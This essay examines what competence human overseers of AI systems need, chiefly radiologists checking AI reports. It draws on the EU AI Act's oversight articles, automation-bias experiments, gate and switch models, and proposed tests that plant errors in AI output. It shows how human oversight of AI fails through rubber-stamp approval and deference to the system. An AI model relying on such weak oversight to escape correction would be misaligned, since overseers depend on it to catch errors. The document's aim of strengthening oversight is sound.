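Even a patient who is plainly ratifying the AI's advice should keep her authority. Many patients have always agreed with their surgeons in the same way, and nobody thought they lacked capacity. Taking the decision away from Nora would also achieve little, because a surrogate might ratify the same recommendation. She needs another conversation, preferably with someone who will make the best case for monitoring. Staff should offer this conversation as readily to patients who accept the AI's advice as to those who refuse it, so that patients who disagree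 are not the only ones who have to explain themselves.

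## What must a person who approves AI advice for others be able to do?

An overseer is a person whose job is to check an AI system's output about other people and override it if necessary. A radiologist who reviews an AI system's reports on other people's scans is an overseer, and she is failing at her job if she accepts whatever the system reports. Nora, as a patient, may accept whatever her hospital's AI system recommends and still keep her authority over her treatment. The modest competence threshold that protects patients is therefore too low for overseers.

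This is partly because other people bear the risk. A patient who knowingly refuses treatment accepts the risk to herself, but a radiologist who approves a report that misses a woman's cancer can't accept the harm on her behalf.

The overseer's role also exists to catch errors. Mrs Candura had authority over her leg because it was hers, and she didn't have to be good at making decisions about it. A radiologist has no such claim to a stranger's mammogram. The hospital has her review it because it expects this to reduce harmful mistakes, and if it doesn't, her review only delays the results.

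Wrongly failing a radiologist on a competence test also does her less harm than wrongly finding a patient incapable. The patient loses control of her own body, while the radiologist gets more training or different work. A hospital must presume that its patients have capacity, but it can reasonably make a radiologist prove her competence before she starts. It can also require more of her when the stakes are higher, without facing the objections to a sliding scale for patients.

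Much the same applies to an official who approves an AI system's recommendation to stop someone's disability benefit. If anything, he should be better at catching errors, because a patient can refuse an operation, but a claimant can only appeal afterwards.

Doctors ask a daughter to decide for her unconscious father because she knows what he would want. Nobody expects her to find mistakes in his scan, so she is not an overseer in this sense. An overseer also does not gain the patient's authority. Nora's surgeon should check the system's recommendation, but Nora still decides whether to have the operation.

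### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including certain systems for medicine, hiring, credit scoring and public administration. *Article 14* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A supplier must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

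- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

A supplier could do all this even if the hospital's radiologist never read the manual. Article 26 therefore requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Neither article specifies how much competence is necessary. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

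Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of such products, so the later date would normally apply to an AI system that reads mammograms.

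Some systems may be exempt for much longer. If a system is already on the market before the relevant date, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly, and new copies of the same model count as already on the market. A private hospital could still be using an unchanged 2027 system in 2035 without having to comply with either article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

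The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 for some products if other EU safety law protects people equally well. This power doesn't cover Article 26. Under the amended Act, organisations must help their staff learn about AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. That rule is about general AI literacy. An overseer still needs "the necessary competence", and it is still up to the courts to decide what that means.

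### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two positions a person can have in an AI-assisted decision. A radiologist who must sign every report before it goes out is a gate. If reports go out automatically but she can stop or change them, she is a switch. Engineers usually call a gate a "human in the loop" and a switch a "human on the loop". Someone who has thirty seconds to object before software goes ahead is also a switch, because the software doesn't need their approval.

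Nobody can operate without Nora's consent, so she has the final say even if she would never notice a mistake in the recommendation. But having the final say isn't enough to make someone a useful overseer. Baum and Laux describe a person who has to click "approve" for every decision and does so without using any judgement. The process can't continue without that person's approval, but the results are the same as if the software approved everything itself.

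They think the EU's data-protection law is weak on this point. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a person's thoughtless click might be enough to avoid the restriction. The AI Act goes further by requiring somebody to be ready and able to intervene.

Baum and Laux define an overseer as a kind of switch, someone prepared and positioned to monitor a system and step in to reduce its risks substantially. This understates the value of a gate, where nothing goes ahead without a person's approval. If a radiologist is off sick, reports that need her signature wait, but they would go out unchecked if she only had the power to stop them. A hospital should probably prefer a gate for mammograms, where a day's delay rarely matters, as long as the radiologist checks the reports properly. With a system that watches intensive-care patients for signs of collapse, a patient could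 die while it waits for a signature.

The same person often both uses the AI's advice and oversees it. A radiologist may use the system's markings to write her report and also be responsible for noticing when they are wrong. Baum and Laux worry that she will lose the critical distance she needs. They describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that her sense of danger comes partly from its predictions. She may then overlook the same patients the system does. They suggest that someone independent should review patterns across many decisions, and that software should show the overseer where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

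### What an effective overseer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a fuller account, which grew out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight. They divide the overseer's work into monitoring and intervening. To monitor a system, she must have the relevant information, notice the signs of trouble in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, she needs:

- authority, including permission to change the output
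- the skill to make the right change
- willingness to act, which depends partly on how responsible she feels
- awareness of the situation, meaning a correct picture of what is going on
- coordination with any other overseers.

The intervention must also be feasible. A senior radiologist may have all five of these and recognise bleeding that an AI system missed on a head scan, but she can't do much for the patient if the scan reaches her two days later. Oversight can also fail through poor coordination. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that neither of its two overseers would take full responsibility, perhaps because each relied on the other.

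| Patient's ability | AI Act | Gaube and colleagues | Baum and Laux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding her options | Understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Relevant skill and information | Systematic preparation |
| Appreciating that the facts apply to her | Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness of the situation | Conscious monitoring |
| Reasoning from her own values | Decide when to disregard the output | Judge whether the evidence warrants intervention | Judgement at least partly independent of the system |
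| Expressing a choice | Override or stop the system | Authority and willingness to act | A position from which to intervene |
| No counterpart | Training and support from the employer | Coordination and a feasible intervention | A substantial reduction in risk |

The rows match only roughly. A patient can reason well from values that nobody else shares, but an overseer has to apply professional standards that her colleagues would recognise. The last row differs most, because an overseer's effectiveness depends heavily on her employer. Even an excellent radiologist can't oversee AI well if her hospital gives her too many scans. Gaube and colleagues warn in particular about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

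### When authority is only formal

A radiologist may have every permission she needs and still accept the AI's mistakes. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a 2023 randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed ruptures of a knee ligament from MRI scans, both with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI.

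The 45.5% is the share of clinicians' errors with AI that came from automation bias. It is not their overall error rate, and it doesn't show that AI made them worse. If they had made 100 errors alone and 60 with AI, about 27 of the 60 would have come from automation bias. Patients would still have been better off, but an overseer's job is to prevent those 27 errors.

An experiment with mammograms shows more directly what happens when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. According to the review, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions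 were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

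In fairness to the readers, the researchers had given them reason to trust the product. On Raz's account of authority, a patient can sensibly defer to an adviser with a good track record, but an overseer can't rely on that record in the same way, because her job is to catch the system's failures.

Warning people that AI advice is unreliable may not stop them from following it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. This is a problem for the part of Article 14 that calls only for overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, since people can know about the bias and still have it.

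These studies all involved images. Language models might be worse, because fluent and confident text can make an answer seem more certain than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible, but the studies it identified did not test it directly. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, lay users did little to filter out the models' bad suggestions, which is some indirect evidence. Physicians should do better, because they seem better than lay people at telling good chatbot answers from poor ones. But comparing answers is easier than noticing, under time pressure, that a single persuasive answer is wrong.

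An overseer can also lose the skill that qualified her. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study of doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. At those rates, they would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 colonoscopies.

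The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain some of the fall. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and followed only six endoscopists. Beginners may learn from a system that points things out, while experienced doctors may stop looking as hard. Neither study is strong enough to establish that, but the fall in the first study is a good reason not to treat a test passed years ago as proof of present skill.

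### Four possible minimum standards

The least demanding standard would require only the four abilities. A radiologist would have to understand the report, accept that it might affect a real patient, give a coherent reason for approving it and say yes or no. Nearly all radiologists would pass, including one who missed every error the system made. This standard would exclude an overseer who was delirious or very drunk, but it is far too low to protect the patients of other overseers.

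A hospital could instead require her to say when the system is unreliable. She might need to know that it does badly on scans from an older machine, or that nobody has tested it on women with breast implants. This is close to what Article 14 expects, and she could learn it in an afternoon if the supplier had done the testing. It should be a requirement, but the chest X-ray research suggests that knowing a system's weaknesses doesn't ensure that a person will resist its advice.

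A more demanding standard would require the approver to catch a set share of the errors planted in AI advice, such as 80%, since catching errors is her job. It would also have to limit how often she overrides correct advice, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

The fair comparison is between the AI system alone and the system with an approver checking it. Requiring the approver to outperform the system would be the most demanding standard. A radiologist who is less accurate than the system overall might still improve its results if she reliably recognises one kind of scan that it gets wrong. Gaube and colleagues use the term "synergy" for people and AI together doing better than either alone, and they treat it as a harder goal than detecting errors. Their least demanding goal is a safe handover, in which a person takes over once the system fails or reaches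 its limits.

Dratsch's mammograms can show how far apart these standards are. Suppose a hospital used the 40 later mammograms as a test. The simulated system was right on 28 and wrong on 12, so it would score 70% alone. A very experienced reader rated 82.3% correctly when the system was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, so her expected score is:

28 × 0.823 + 12 × 0.455 = 28.5 out of 40, or 71%

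The same calculation gives 25.7 for a moderately experienced reader and 24.7 for an inexperienced one.

| Standard | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the four abilities | Presumably passes | Presumably passes | Presumably passes |
| Can say when the system is unreliable | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Corrects 80% of the errors | Fails (20%) | Fails (25%) | Fails (46%) |
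| Beats the system's 70% | Fails (62%) | Fails (64%) | Passes (71%) |

The typical reader in every group would fail the 80% standard, and would still fail if it were lowered to 50%. Only the very experienced readers would outperform the system, by half a mammogram in 40, which could easily be luck. The test is slightly harsh, because a reader might notice that a suggestion was wrong and then choose another wrong rating. Readers also got about a fifth of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was right, so some of their failures weren't caused by automation bias.

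Outperforming the AI becomes harder as the AI improves. If the system had been wrong on only two of the 40 mammograms, it would have scored 38, while a very experienced reader with the same rates as before would have scored about 32, although she was no less skilled. The real gap might be smaller, because she would probably overrule a better system less often. For some narrow tasks, systems are already good enough to cause this problem. *Artificial intelligence demonstrates comparable diagnostic accuracy to radiologists* (de Oliveira, Zotter and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of studies on knee ligament tears, and its title states its conclusion. If a system is about as accurate as a typical radiologist, many radiologists won't improve on it simply by substituting their own judgement.

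The result depends on the task and the system. *Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies* describes a 2025 test of a system that detects several knee conditions. The researchers recruited only four trainee radiologists, because early results did not justify including experts. The trainees did better with the system's help, but an expert might well have been able to correct the system.

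Counting all errors equally can also make an overseer look worse than she is. Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 mammograms, misses 10 cancers and raises 40 false alarms. A radiologist finds six of the missed cancers but also recalls 60 healthy women whom the system had correctly cleared. The total rises from 50 errors to 104, so she fails by that measure. But if missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the harm falls from the equivalent of 240 false alarms to 180. A hospital should therefore compare harms, and should decide how to weigh them before it sees the results.

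Few people could now meet the two harder standards if a hospital set a high detection rate or the AI was very good. This shortage doesn't justify keeping someone in the role who can't do it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm without giving them the power to prevent it, while everyone else believes a human is in control.

It may be more realistic to ask a team to meet the standard. If two very experienced readers each corrected 45.5% of the errors independently, together they would correct about 70%. They would not be independent if both saw the same wrong suggestion first, so one of them should read the scan before seeing the AI's suggestion.

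### Testing overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether an organisation complies with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist covering, for example, whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure how many errors they catch.

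Checklists are easy to use and would identify a hospital that had trained nobody, but a radiologist in Dratsch's experiment could have met every requirement and still have followed most of the AI's wrong suggestions. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, similarly complains that regulators can see that a hospital appointed and trained someone, but that this is a poor guide to whether that person could overrule the system when necessary.

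Experiments measure the right thing, but they need time, money and people who know how to run them, as Langer and colleagues point out. The results may not carry over to another hospital or system. The researchers suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used a design that a hospital could adapt. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. They read each scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, and on half of the scans the AI had flagged at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. A hospital would also need scans on which the AI had missed something, because a reader who is good at rejecting false alarms may still overlook what the AI missed.

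A small test can easily give the wrong result. Suppose a hospital plants 12 errors and passes anyone who catches at least 10. A radiologist who catches 80% of errors in the long run has a 44% chance of failing, while one who catches only 60% has an 8% chance of passing. With 100 planted errors and a pass mark of 75, those chances fall to about 9% and well under 1%. But if only one scan in 20 contained an error, as might be the case in practice, each radiologist would have to read 2,000 scans to encounter all 100.

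Making errors more common would shorten the test but make it less realistic. Someone who finds a mistake in every third scan stays alert, but people are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. A hospital could instead plant errors in ordinary work over several months and remove each one before the report reached a patient. This would need safeguards, because a planted error left in a report could hurt someone.

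Officials who approve benefit decisions are hard to test because it is hard to agree on what counts as an error. An auditor can plant a miscalculated income and see whether the official notices. Planting an unfair decision is harder because, as Langer and colleagues note, fairness has several definitions and no decision-maker can satisfy all of them at once. An official could pass a test of arithmetic and still approve decisions that treat some claimants badly.

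Langer and colleagues also say it is unclear how often organisations should repeat these tests. A new version of the AI system is an obvious reason to retest, because an overseer may have learned to look for mistakes that the new version no longer makes. The colonoscopy results suggest retesting after long periods of AI use even if the system hasn't changed.

A test should also reproduce the conditions of the job. A radiologist who catches 90% of planted errors in a quiet room may catch far fewer at the end of a shift, when overruling the system means writing an explanation and keeping 60 other patients waiting. If she normally has one minute per scan, she should have the same in the test.
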